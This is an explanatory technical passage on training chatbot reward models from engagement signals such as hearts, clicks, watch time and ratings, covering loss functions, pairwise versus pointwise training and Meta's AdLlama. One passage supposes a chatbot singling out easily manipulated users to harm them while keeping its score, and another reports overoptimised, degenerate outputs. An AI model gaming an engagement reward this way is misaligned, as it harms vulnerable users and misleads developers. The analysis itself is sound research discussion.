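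With more data, Wang and colleagues' models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers, and the larger models also got better at recognising correct ones. The models did not improve steadily at predicting subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that some tests of these preferences reward a particular style, such as longer answers, while their models became more neutral about style as they grew. There may also be no single ranking on matters of taste for the votes to reveal.

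### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot's reply suits 95% of users and harms the other 5%. If 2% of the users it suits leave a heart and none of the users it harms do, the reply gets hearts from 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% of all users. A harmless alternative gets hearts from 1.8% of all users. A reward model that predicts both rates perfectly will score the harmful reply higher.

If the 5% withhold all their hearts, the reply's heart rate falls only from 2% to 1.9%, and nobody can leave fewer than zero hearts, however badly the reply hurt them. If a chatbot could recognise easily manipulated users, it could treat only them badly and its score would barely fall.

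Pairwise comparisons hide disagreement in a different way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who gave it. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training then ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

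$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of possible replies. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen replies and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each reply matches the number it actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores end up in the same order as the wins.

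Comparisons record which reply each user prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is a minor nuisance to the 80% of users who are well off (−1 each) and very valuable to the other 20% (+20 each). The average benefit is +3.2, but a reply that includes the information loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't. If users reported these values as numbers, a model trained to predict them with squared error would recover the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover it from comparisons alone. The share of users who give a reply a heart has the same limitation, since each user can give only one heart, however much the reply helped.

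The Borda count also depends on which other replies are in the comparisons. Suppose 60% of users rank three replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. But B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. B may be a good choice, since nobody ranks it last, but A would win if C were not in the data. The 60% could also make A win by pretending to like B least. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive to misreport.

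These problems are less serious when disagreement is random and affects every reply in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order then normally matches the order of average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also proves a limit on how much average benefit the Borda winner can lose when individuals choose noisily. People with a slight preference then often pick the other reply, so the share of wins partly reflects how strongly people feel. The guarantee weakens as people's choices become more consistent.

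Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which standard each judgment used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did so 13% of the time, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. They tested only how the reward models ranked answers, not a chatbot trained with those models.

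This remedy won't work on a log with one heart or no heart per impression. Such a log looks the same whether every user has a 1.9% chance of leaving a heart or 95% have a 2% chance and the rest have none. To tell these cases apart, engineers need a record of who is in each group so they can count each group separately, which brings back the problem of small counts. If the harmed group has 100 impressions and no hearts, a prior of 200 impressions at 1.9% puts its rate at 1.3%, and an ordinary group would also get no hearts in 100 impressions about 15% of the time. After 1,000 impressions without a heart, the estimate falls to 0.3%, far enough below 1.9% to distinguish the group.

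## Which loss function suits a rate?

A loss function measures the gap between a prediction and the outcome, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. Because no reward model fits every reply perfectly, the choice of loss affects which errors remain. Engineers usually choose cross-entropy for yes-or-no reactions such as clicks and hearts. Han and colleagues used it to train Meta's heart model, and Nie and colleagues used it for most of the user signals they tried on Meta's AI characters.

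### Cross-entropy with a fractional target

Let p be the share of impressions that drew a reaction and q the share that the model predicts. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L(p,q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

with natural logarithms. For a single impression, p is 1 or 0, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the user did. The formula works just as well when p is a fraction such as 0.04. Its slope is

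$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

which is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it, so the loss reaches its minimum at q = p. That minimum is usually above zero, because even a model that knows the exact rate can't tell which users will react. Subtracting it leaves the part of the loss that comes from predicting the wrong rate:

$$L(p,q) - L(p,p) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

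This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that a KL penalty uses, applied here to the true and predicted chances of a reaction.

At a heart rate of 0.1%, a perfect model has a loss of 0.0079, and a model that predicts twice the true rate has a loss of 0.0082. A small loss therefore means little by itself. A better test is whether the reward model has a lower loss than one that predicts the average rate for every reply.

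Now take an item with k reactions in n impressions. Adding up the loss over all n impressions gives

$$-k\log q - (n-k)\log(1-q) = n \, L\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n},\, q\right)$$

The left side is the loss from n separate rows, and the right side is the loss from a single row with target k/n and weight n. Both equal the negative logarithm of the binomial probability of k reactions, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on q. All three produce the same fit, so an engineer can replace 10,000 rows with one. This works only if the rows have the same inputs. If the model also uses the time of day or facts about the user, merging the rows loses that information.

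Leaving out the weight changes the predicted rate. Suppose one item has 3 clicks in 40 impressions, another has 400 in 10,000, and the model receives the same inputs for both. With weights, it predicts 4.0% for both. Without weights, it predicts 5.75%, because the 40 impressions count as much as the 10,000.

### When the data are not binomial

The binomial model assumes that impressions are independent and that items with the same inputs have the same true rate. Real logs violate both assumptions. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, showed that the cross-entropy estimate of the average rate still converges on the true value as data accumulate. This holds for any target between 0 and 1, such as a proportion or a share of income.

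A neural network typically outputs the log-odds z, which the formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to z is q − p, where p is the observed rate. Averaged over many cases, this gradient depends only on the average of p, not on how p varies around it, so it is zero when q equals the true mean. Recovering the true mean requires a model that can express it for every combination of inputs. The usual margins of error can be wrong when the data aren't binomial, and Papke and Wooldridge give corrected ones.

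They tested the method on participation rates in American workplace pension plans, where employers often match part of what workers pay in. In a straight-line model, each additional ten cents of matching per dollar raised participation by 1.6 percentage points. In the cross-entropy model, the first ten cents raised it by 2.9 points for an average-sized firm, and the effect was smaller at higher match rates. A test for incorrect functional form strongly rejected the straight line but not the cross-entropy model, although a different test found some misfit in the latter.

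Cross-entropy can still weight the data badly. Clicks are overdispersed when they vary more than a binomial model allows, usually because items that look alike to the model have different true rates. The beta-binomial model handles this by assuming that the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The variance of an item's observed rate is then

$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right) = \frac{q(1-q)}{n}\left(1 + \frac{n-1}{\kappa+1}\right)$$

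where κ is the same number that set the strength of shrinkage, and is larger when items are more alike. With κ = 200, an item with 40 impressions carries as much information about the shared rate as 33.5 independent impressions. An item with 10,000 carries as much as 197, and no item can exceed 201. Further impressions reveal more about that item but little about others like it.

Weighting ordinary cross-entropy by these smaller numbers keeps Papke and Wooldridge's guarantee. Fitting the full beta-binomial model also estimates κ, but its estimate of the mean can be wrong if the true rates don't follow a beta distribution. *Two-Part Models for Fractional Responses Defined as Ratios of Integers* uses the number of workers in each plan to develop binomial models of the same pension data, including one that allows for overdispersion.

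### Squared error and other alternatives

Squared error, (q − p)², also reaches its minimum at the true mean. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, it would give the same answer as cross-entropy. The two differ in how training gets there:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{cross-entropy}}}{dz} = q-p \qquad\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{squared}}}{dz} = 2(q-p)\,q(1-q)$$

When the predicted rate q is 0.1%, the extra factor q(1 − q) in the squared-error gradient is about 0.001. If a user then leaves a heart, the gradient has size 0.999 under cross-entropy and 0.002 under squared error, so a model trained with squared error barely learns from the event it is supposed to predict.

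With a sigmoid output, squared error scales each reply's gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted heart rate. This factor is about 0.001 when p is 0.1% and 0.09 when p is 10%, so replies that often get hearts dominate the training. A higher learning rate would fix this if every reply had the same heart rate, and optimisers that rescale gradients partly compensate for small ones. Predicting 11% for a true rate of 10% adds 100 times as much loss under squared error as predicting 0.2% for a true rate of 0.1%, but only 1.7 times as much under cross-entropy. Since a typical reply's heart rate is near 0.1%, doubling it is usually the more serious error.

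Squared error is reasonable for rates between about 30% and 70%, where q(1 − q) stays between 0.21 and 0.25. It can't exceed 1 on any row, so a few false or malicious labels do limited damage. Absolute error, |q − p|, is a poor choice for single reactions, whatever the rate, because predicting the median minimizes it. If fewer than half of users leave a heart, the median is zero, and a model trained on absolute error would learn to predict zero.

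Some analysts convert each observed rate to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit those with squared error. Log-odds are undefined when the rate is exactly 0 or 1, as it always is for a single impression. In Papke and Wooldridge's data, about 40% of the 401(k) plans had every eligible worker enrolled, so an analyst would have had to alter those observations to use this method.

Even when no observed rate is exactly 0 or 1, squared error on log-odds doesn't estimate the average rate. Suppose half of a group of similar items have a click rate of 1% and half have 20%. The average is 10.5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 4.8%. Squared error on log-odds suits items with many impressions, when the analyst wants to know how a feature multiplies the odds and doesn't need to predict totals.

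Poisson regression is the standard choice when a user can act more than once, as with messages per session or hearts per hour. It models the logarithm of the expected count as

$$\log E[k] = \log n + z$$

The term log n, called the offset, accounts for exposure, such as hours of use, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. Like cross-entropy, Poisson regression estimates the mean consistently even when the counts don't follow its distribution. This matters for chat messages because a few users send thousands. For rare yes-or-no reactions, cross-entropy and the Poisson loss are almost identical, because −log(1 − q) is very close to q when q is small. For common reactions, Poisson regression can predict a rate above 100%.

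### Correcting for resampled data

Only about a thousand of a million randomly chosen replies from Meta's assistant would have a heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had a heart. This gives the model far more hearts to learn from without using more compute, but it also makes the model overestimate how often hearts occur.

The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a row with a heart enters the training set with probability a, and a row without one enters with probability b. Then for every reply x,

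$$\text{odds in training}(x) = \frac{a}{b} \times \text{true odds}(x)$$

With Meta's figures, the overall odds rise from 0.001/0.999 to 0.1/0.9, which makes a/b equal to 111. The logarithm of 111 is 4.71, so subtracting 4.71 from the model's log-odds restores the true scale:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z-4.71)}}$$

A raw prediction of 10% becomes 0.1%, 50% becomes 0.9% and 90% becomes 7.5%. Dividing every prediction by 100 would be wrong because it would turn 50% into 0.5% instead of 0.9%.

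The correction assumes that the chance of a row entering the training set depends only on whether it has a heart. If engineers drop most short conversations without hearts, a/b differs between short and long conversations, and no single value corrects both. Another option is to give each row without a heart 111 times the weight of a row with one. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post by a data scientist, uses this kind of reweighting in a simulation and recovers the original average to within about 1%.

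Whichever method they use, engineers should check calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates. They can group replies by predicted rate and count the hearts in each group. This takes a lot of data when reactions are rare. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 hearts per group, or about 400,000 impressions.

The correction lowers every log-odds score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which of several replies to one prompt scores highest. It is essential for forecasting, because without it the model would predict about 100 times too many hearts.

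The correction also matters when engineers add the predicted heart rate to another reward, such as a score for helpfulness. The uncorrected model turns the gap between true rates of 0.1% and 0.2% into 8.2 percentage points, 82 times the true gap. It turns the gap between 5% and 10% into 7.1 points, 1.4 times the true gap. No single weight on the heart score can undo both distortions. Adding log-odds instead of probabilities avoids the problem because the error is then the same for every reply.

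Uncorrected scores can affect reinforcement learning even when hearts are the only reward, because it maximises the average score. Suppose one chatbot always writes replies with a true heart rate of 1%, while another writes half its replies at 2.1% and half at zero. The second earns slightly more hearts, but its uncorrected scores average 35%, compared with 53% for the first.

### Watch time

Watch time can be any number of seconds, but YouTube predicted it with a loss designed for yes-or-no outcomes. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) trained a model to predict clicks, weighting each clicked impression by how long the user watched and each unclicked impression by 1.

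Suppose users click on a video with probability p and then watch for t seconds on average. The weighted loss is

$$-p\,t\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p\,t}{1-p} = \frac{E(T)}{1-p}$$

where E(T) = pt is the expected watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero. If p is small, the odds are almost equal to the expected watch time. For a video that 1% of users click and then watch for 300 seconds, the expected watch time is 3 seconds and the odds are 3.03. YouTube therefore ranked videos by e^z, the odds, instead of converting the output to a probability.

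The shortcut is inaccurate when clicks are common. In a simulation with a 50% click rate, *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* got a prediction of 12.6 from the model when the true average was 6.3. The error can also put videos in the wrong order. A video that half of users click and watch for 10 seconds is worth 5 seconds per impression, but its odds are 10. A video that 10% click and watch for 70 seconds is worth 7 seconds per impression, but its odds are only 7.8, so the model ranks it lower. Engineers can remove the error by also counting each clicked impression as a negative example with weight 1, which makes the odds exactly pt.

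Feeds that play videos automatically have no clicks. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, adapted YouTube's method by treating the longest 40% of views as clicks. Because p is now about 0.4, the paper corrects the odds by multiplying them by 1 − p. On Kuaishou's data, the adapted method ranked views better than squared error did, putting 69.4% of pairs in the right order compared with 68.4%. But it was much worse at predicting watch time, with an average absolute error of 65.7 compared with 28.2.

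Kuaishou's own method, D2Q, groups videos by length, predicts how a view's watch time will rank within its group, and converts that rank back into a watch time. A version with 20 groups ordered 71.5% of pairs correctly and had an average error of 26.6. In a one-day live test, a version with 30 groups raised total watch time by 0.75% over squared error, while the adapted YouTube method raised it by 0.18%. Kuaishou's usual improvement from a new algorithm was about 0.1%.

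Other methods predict more than an average. *CREAD* (2024) divides watch time into intervals, trains classifiers on them, and adds up the results to recover a time in seconds. This works because expected watch time equals the sum, over every second, of the probability that the user is still watching. Each probability is a rate, so cross-entropy suits it.

Squared error estimates only the mean watch time, and a few very long views can dominate training. Mixture models describe the whole spread of watch times with several overlapping curves, for example one for quick skips and others for partial and complete views. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) argues for such a model on the grounds that squared error assumes normally distributed watch times. This overstates the problem, since squared error doesn't need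 that assumption to estimate the mean.

Mixtures can do worse than squared error. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov et al., 2026) tests the 2025 model on 282 million views from a Russian short-video platform. The model ordered only 65.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.7% for squared error, and some of its curves had collapsed into narrow spikes around individual training examples. The paper's own mixture first predicts whether the user will skip the video, and starts training with the other curves spread out. It ordered 71.9% of pairs correctly, though the model trained on squared error still had the lowest squared error. The more practical gain was in predicting whether someone would watch for over a minute. Given one view that lasted over a minute and one that didn't, the new mixture ranked them correctly 89%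 of the time, compared with 85% for squared error.

Gulevskaia and colleagues then ran a six-week live test against the platform's existing watch-time predictor. Users skipped 6.2% fewer videos and watched 9.3% more videos per session, but total viewing time did not change, so predicting watch time better doesn't always increase it.

The newest of these methods keeps the full distribution available after training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Scalar*, point out that an average can hide very different behaviour. An average of 10 seconds on a 20-second video could mean that everyone stops halfway, or that half leave at once and half watch to the end. Their model predicts watch time and one of four outcomes: leaving early, watching part, finishing, or playing for more than 110% of the video's length. It passes 27 summary numbers to the systems that rank videos. On three public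 datasets, its average error was 1.9% to 8.5% lower than that of the best of nine earlier methods. The data don't distinguish viewers who chose to replay a video from those who let it loop.

### Stars and grades

The simplest way to model star ratings is to predict the average with squared error. This treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from three to four, and it hides disagreement. A reply that gets four stars from 90% of users and one star from 10% averages 3.7, and so does a reply that gets four stars from 70% and three from 30%.

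Ordinal losses use only the order of the grades. Like WildReward, they ask whether a rating is above each grade in turn, and they apply cross-entropy to each answer. The classic version gives every reply a single score s and learns a cut-off c_k for each grade:

$$P(y>k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-c_k)}}$$

This approach needs little data, but it assumes that whatever raises the chance of four stars also lowers the chance of one star. A risky joke may raise both chances. WildReward avoids this assumption by estimating each probability separately, although its final score still treats the steps between grades as equal. Chai's experiment with star ratings suggests that keeping the probabilities separate is useful, because avoiding low ratings worked better than aiming for four stars.

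Soft labels replace a yes-or-no target with a fraction. An engineer could convert ratings of one to four stars into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and train with cross-entropy. Papke and Wooldridge's result implies that this estimates the same average as squared error does. If many users have rated a reply, the model can instead learn the share of users who gave each rating, which preserves disagreement.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applies soft labels to comparisons between two replies. Annotators often record how much better one reply is, but developers discard much of this detail. For Llama 3, Meta merged "significantly better" with "better" and dropped the weaker preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the first reply, then using 0.75 as the target in the usual Bradley-Terry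 loss. The labels need to be right only on average. Finer labels then have the same expected loss as yes-or-no labels but less random noise.

They tested this with labels simulated by a large reward model. On the RewardBench test, a small Llama model trained on yes-or-no labels picked the better reply 76.7% of the time. Adding a label for ties raised this to 80.2%, and using five levels raised it to 81.0%. A small Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with either three or five levels. But the simulated labels were right on average by design, so the results don't show whether real annotators' labels would be. Users' star ratings probably wouldn't be right on average without adjustment, because users tend to rate generously.

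The table lists the main options for each kind of target.

| Target | Loss | Works when | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reaction, yes or no | Cross-entropy | the model can express the true rate | resampled data inflate the odds |
| Rate over n impressions | Cross-entropy weighted by n | similar items have similar true rates | popular items dominate if they don't |
| Overdispersed counts | Beta-binomial | true rates follow a beta distribution | the mean can be wrong if they don't |
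| Rate between 30% and 70% | Squared error | items have similar numbers of impressions | learns little from rare reactions |
| Log-odds of a rate | Squared error | counts are large | undefined at 0% and 100%; misses the average rate |
| Repeated actions | Poisson with an offset | the count grows in proportion to exposure | can predict yes-or-no rates above 100% |
| Watch time after a click | Weighted logistic regression | clicks are rare | overstates watch time by 1/(1 − p) |
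| Watch time with autoplay | Interval classifiers or mixtures | the intervals or curves fit real viewing | poor estimates in seconds, or collapsed curves |
| Star ratings | Ordinal cross-entropy | the order of the grades is meaningful | a single score can't show divided opinion |
| Graded comparisons | Cross-entropy with soft labels | labels are right on average | biased labels give biased scores |

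## Is it better to predict the rate or only which response did better?

A pointwise model learns to predict each response's reaction rate, while a pairwise model learns only which of two responses did better. A system that chooses between replies to one prompt needs only their order, which is one reason to use pairwise training. Pairwise training also removes some distortions that pointwise training leaves in, but it discards information.

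### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a restaurant tests two advertising texts under the same picture and gets click-through rates of 4.0% and 4.4%, while an estate agent's two texts get 1.0% and 1.1%. More than 99% of the variance in these four rates lies between the two businesses. A pointwise model can therefore remove nearly all of its squared error by learning to distinguish the businesses, without learning which wording works. A pairwise model compares only texts from the same business. Those texts share a picture and topic, so the effects of both cancel and the model has to predict the result from the wording.

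Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this by splitting the reward for response a to prompt x into two parts:

$$r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x)$$

Because b depends only on the prompt here, subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt removes it, even if b is too complicated for the model to learn. A pointwise model has to fit b too, and errors in fitting b can distort its estimate of f. But if the old policy usually gave similar responses to a prompt, few pairs differ in quality, and a pointwise model can learn more by comparing responses across prompts. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, pointwise training outperformed pairwise training when b was zero and informative pairs were rare, but pairwise training outperformed it as b grew.

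They also tested both methods on a Llama model's replies to 1,000 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models as the labels. Pairwise training picked better replies once each training prompt had at least 64 scored replies. With 512, it cut the average gap in score between the chosen reply and the best available one by 10% to 24%. Chatbot logs usually have only one reply per prompt, so they contain no pairs of replies to the same prompt.

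Lee and colleagues' pairwise method predicts the size of the difference between two rewards. The usual Bradley-Terry loss uses only the winner, so a text that wins 3.1% to 3.0% counts the same as one that wins 6% to 3%. This may discard a lot of useful information. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared models trained on ratings with Bradley-Terry models, using HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies that people had both rated and compared. The models trained on ratings did much better. But annotators try to use one scale for every prompt, so their ratings probably contain less of b than click rates do.

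Pairwise scores also have no common zero across prompts. If the restaurant's text scores 2 and the estate agent's scores 1, we still don't know which gets more clicks. This is a problem when a system has to forecast clicks or decide whether to show an advertisement at all. It doesn't affect training a language model to write better replies, because adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the best policy, even with a KL penalty.

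### Meta's AdLlama

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe AdLlama, a model that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. They built it on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. The training data came from an older Meta tool that lets advertisers test several human-written texts while keeping the picture, title and targeting the same. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each, paired texts from the same advertisement, and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They used the resulting pairs, about 7 million, to train a Bradley-Terry reward model.

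They also tried a pointwise model that predicted each text's click-through rate, and found it worse at ordering similar texts, though they give no figures. The likely reason, as in the restaurant example, is that click rates differ far more between industries than between two wordings of one advertisement. But pairing may not have removed every difference besides wording. The older tool automatically looks for the best-performing version, so it may have shown the two texts to different people within the same target group.

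The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is low but not unusual. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, put the accuracy of earlier reward models for advertising pictures at about 58%, and tested their own pictures on live shoppers instead of relying on such a model. People did no better than chance when *LOLA* (2024) asked them to pick the catchier of two headlines from the website Upworthy's tests, even though every pair had significantly different click rates.

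Jiang and colleagues then trained AdLlama with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL} - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

where r is the reward model's score for a new text y, given the advertiser's original text x. Besides the usual KL penalty, the formula has a length penalty, which counts tokens. The team added it because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

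Training reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation. They chose which version to keep using a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small set of human judgments. The second model can reveal errors specific to the pairs the first was trained on, but not errors that come from using click data in general, so the human judgments were the more independent check.

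The A/B test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Half got AdLlama and half got a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Jiang and colleagues counted clicks on all the advertisements each advertiser created to prompt an immediate action, whether or not the advertiser used the model's suggestions. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03, 95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%).

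Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests they liked its texts. But more variations give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which may account for some of the extra clicks. The test can't show whether pairwise training is better than pointwise, because the control model was trained without a reward model of either kind.

The p-value depends heavily on how the analysis treats overdispersion. In a binomial regression, Jiang and colleagues found that advertisers' click counts varied about 8.4 times as much as the model allows. The table shows how this changes the results for the estimated effect of 0.065 on the regression's log scale.

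| How the analysis treats the extra variation | Standard error | Effect in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| ignores it | 0.0025 | 26 |
| multiplies every variance by 8.4 | 0.0073 | 9 |
| estimates it from each advertiser's own error (robust) | 0.0299 | 2.2 |

The published p-value uses the robust standard error. A single multiplier probably fails here because the extra variation grows with the number of impressions, as it does in the beta-binomial model. The biggest advertisers then add much more uncertainty than a multiplier of 8.4 allows for.

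Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on. Their test didn't measure purchases either, so if AdLlama's texts attracted curious people who then bought nothing, their clicks would still have counted as successes.

### When luck picks the winner

Suppose text A has a true click-through rate of 3.0%, text B has 3.3%, and each gets 5,000 impressions. The gap between their observed rates will be 0.3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of

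$$\sqrt{\frac{0.030 \times 0.970}{5000} + \frac{0.033 \times 0.967}{5000}} \approx 0.0035$$

or 0.35 points. A therefore comes out ahead about 19.5% of the time, and the pair gets the wrong label. With 2,000 impressions each, the minimum for AdLlama's data, the label would be wrong 29% of the time. Getting this down to 5% takes about 18,000 impressions each.

Wrong labels also make a reward model look worse than it is. If a fifth of the held-out labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would score only 80%, and a model that scored 57% would actually order about 62% of pairs correctly.

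Labelling pairs by their overall rates also makes the scores depend on traffic. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many tests of A and B would learn the chance that B's measured rate comes out higher. With 5,000 impressions per text, that chance is 80%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4. With 50,000, it is 99.7% and the gap is 5.7 for the same two texts. A real reward model pools many different pairs and won't fit any of them exactly, but its scores still depend on both how much better a text is and how much traffic it had.

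*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm from noisy labels on an Alibaba shopping site. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. Models trained on products with at most 100 page views ordered 52.3% of well-measured test pairs correctly, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500.

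One remedy is to give each pair a soft label, as with graded comparisons. These labels often come from rater votes, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes, but engineers can also calculate them from click counts. If two texts have click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% after 5,000 impressions each, a simple calculation gives an 80% chance that the second is better, so the target is 0.8 instead of 1.

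Soft labels can be used with every pair, but setting them requires a realistic estimate of how much texts usually differ. If true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, shrinkage lowers the right label for this pair to 71%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a simpler method, cDPO, which softens labels using one noise rate for all pairs. This suits click data poorly because the error rate varies with the number of impressions. For A and B, it falls from 29% at 2,000 impressions to 0.3% at 50,000.

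Engineers can also drop pairs whose rates are too close. *Learning to Create Better Ads* (2020) did this with pairs of advertisements that shared a picture, and Zhang and colleagues still choose pairs with clear differences. If engineers keep A and B only when their observed rates differ by at least 0.5 points, the share of wrong labels falls from 19.5% to about 4%. But the filter discards 71% of the tests, and the close pairs are the ones from which a model could learn fine distinctions.

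A minimum gap also fails when traffic is low. If two identical texts each have a true rate of 3% and get 500 impressions, their observed rates will differ by more than 0.5 percentage points nearly two-thirds of the time. The filter therefore also needs a minimum number of impressions, which Zhang and colleagues require.

Chen and colleagues instead showed the same titles to a second group of users and halved a pair's weight if the order changed. In live tests against human-written titles, this raised the gain in click-through rate from 3.48% to 3.79%. Giving more weight to pairs with larger gaps raised it to 4.76%. The repeat test needs twice the traffic. For A and B, with 5,000 impressions per text in each group, the two groups would agree on the order 69% of the time, and about 5% of those orders would be wrong. Pooling the two groups would leave 11% of labels wrong but keep every pair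 at full weight.

### Combining ranking with calibration

Advertising platforms need both the order and the rate, because they typically weigh an advertisement's predicted click rate against what the advertiser bids. Many therefore train on both losses at once. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback*, study this version:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i,j} \log\left(1+e^{-(z_i-z_j)}\right)$$

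The sum runs over every pair of a clicked impression i and an unclicked impression j. Here z is the predicted log-odds of a click, and N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of clicked and unclicked impressions. The weight α sets the balance between the two losses.

Researchers disagree about whether cross-entropy and ranking losses conflict. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024) argues that they do, because only cross-entropy sets the overall level of the scores. *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model* (2022) criticizes earlier models that combined the two losses because their output can no longer be read as a click probability. Lin and colleagues argue that both losses push each score in the same direction.

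With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two losses don't conflict, because the true log-odds minimise both. When A and B are each shown once and exactly one is clicked, it is B 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.098. This equals the difference between the log-odds of 3.3% and 3.0%, and unlike the gaps of 1.4 and 5.7, it doesn't depend on traffic. Pairing individual clicks therefore preserves the size of the difference, which is lost when a winner is labelled by overall rates. Real models can't fit every rate, so the balance between the losses still matters.

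Lin and colleagues found that adding some ranking loss improved both the ordering of impressions and the cross-entropy on a public advertising dataset, while too much made both worse. The benefit grew as clicks became rarer. Their explanation is that cross-entropy barely corrects the score of an unclicked impression when its predicted rate is already low. At a predicted rate of 2%, the cross-entropy gradient is 0.02, whereas a ranking loss that compares the same impression with a clicked one predicted at 3% gives a gradient of 0.40. In a month-long test on Tencent's WeChat Moments, the combined loss raised the value of goods sold through advertisements by 0.70% and click-through by 0.16%.

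A newer result favours learning the order first and the rate second. In *MLPlatt*, Bajger, Dusek and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the shopping site Allegro with a ranking loss alone, then trained a small second model to turn its scores into click probabilities. The second model sees the search phrase and the user's device but no product details, so it can learn how often people click in a given context, which is in effect the b that comparisons remove, without changing the order of the results.

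The two-step system's predicted click rates were off by 0.2 percentage points on average, compared with about 3.8 points for a model trained with a combined loss, and the two ranked about equally well. But only the two-step system had a separate calibration stage, and Bajger and colleagues did not test the combined model with the same correction.

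## What happens when a chatbot is optimised against predicted engagement?

A chatbot can write replies unlike anything in its logs, whereas a shopping site that reorders its results can only choose among products it already sells. Training can therefore lead the chatbot to exactly the replies that the reward model scores wrongly. Two Meta teams have described this in live products, Han and colleagues in an assistant trained on heart reactions and Nie and colleagues in AI characters.

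### Training an assistant on hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were linked with retention, plentiful enough and clearly positive. The team admits that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

Their reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that predicted, from up to ten turns of conversation, whether the latest reply would get a heart. On conversations later than its training data, it ranked a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Its scores hardly depended on length (a correlation of 0.10). But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones and gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with refusals, so the team left that problem to a separate safety reward.

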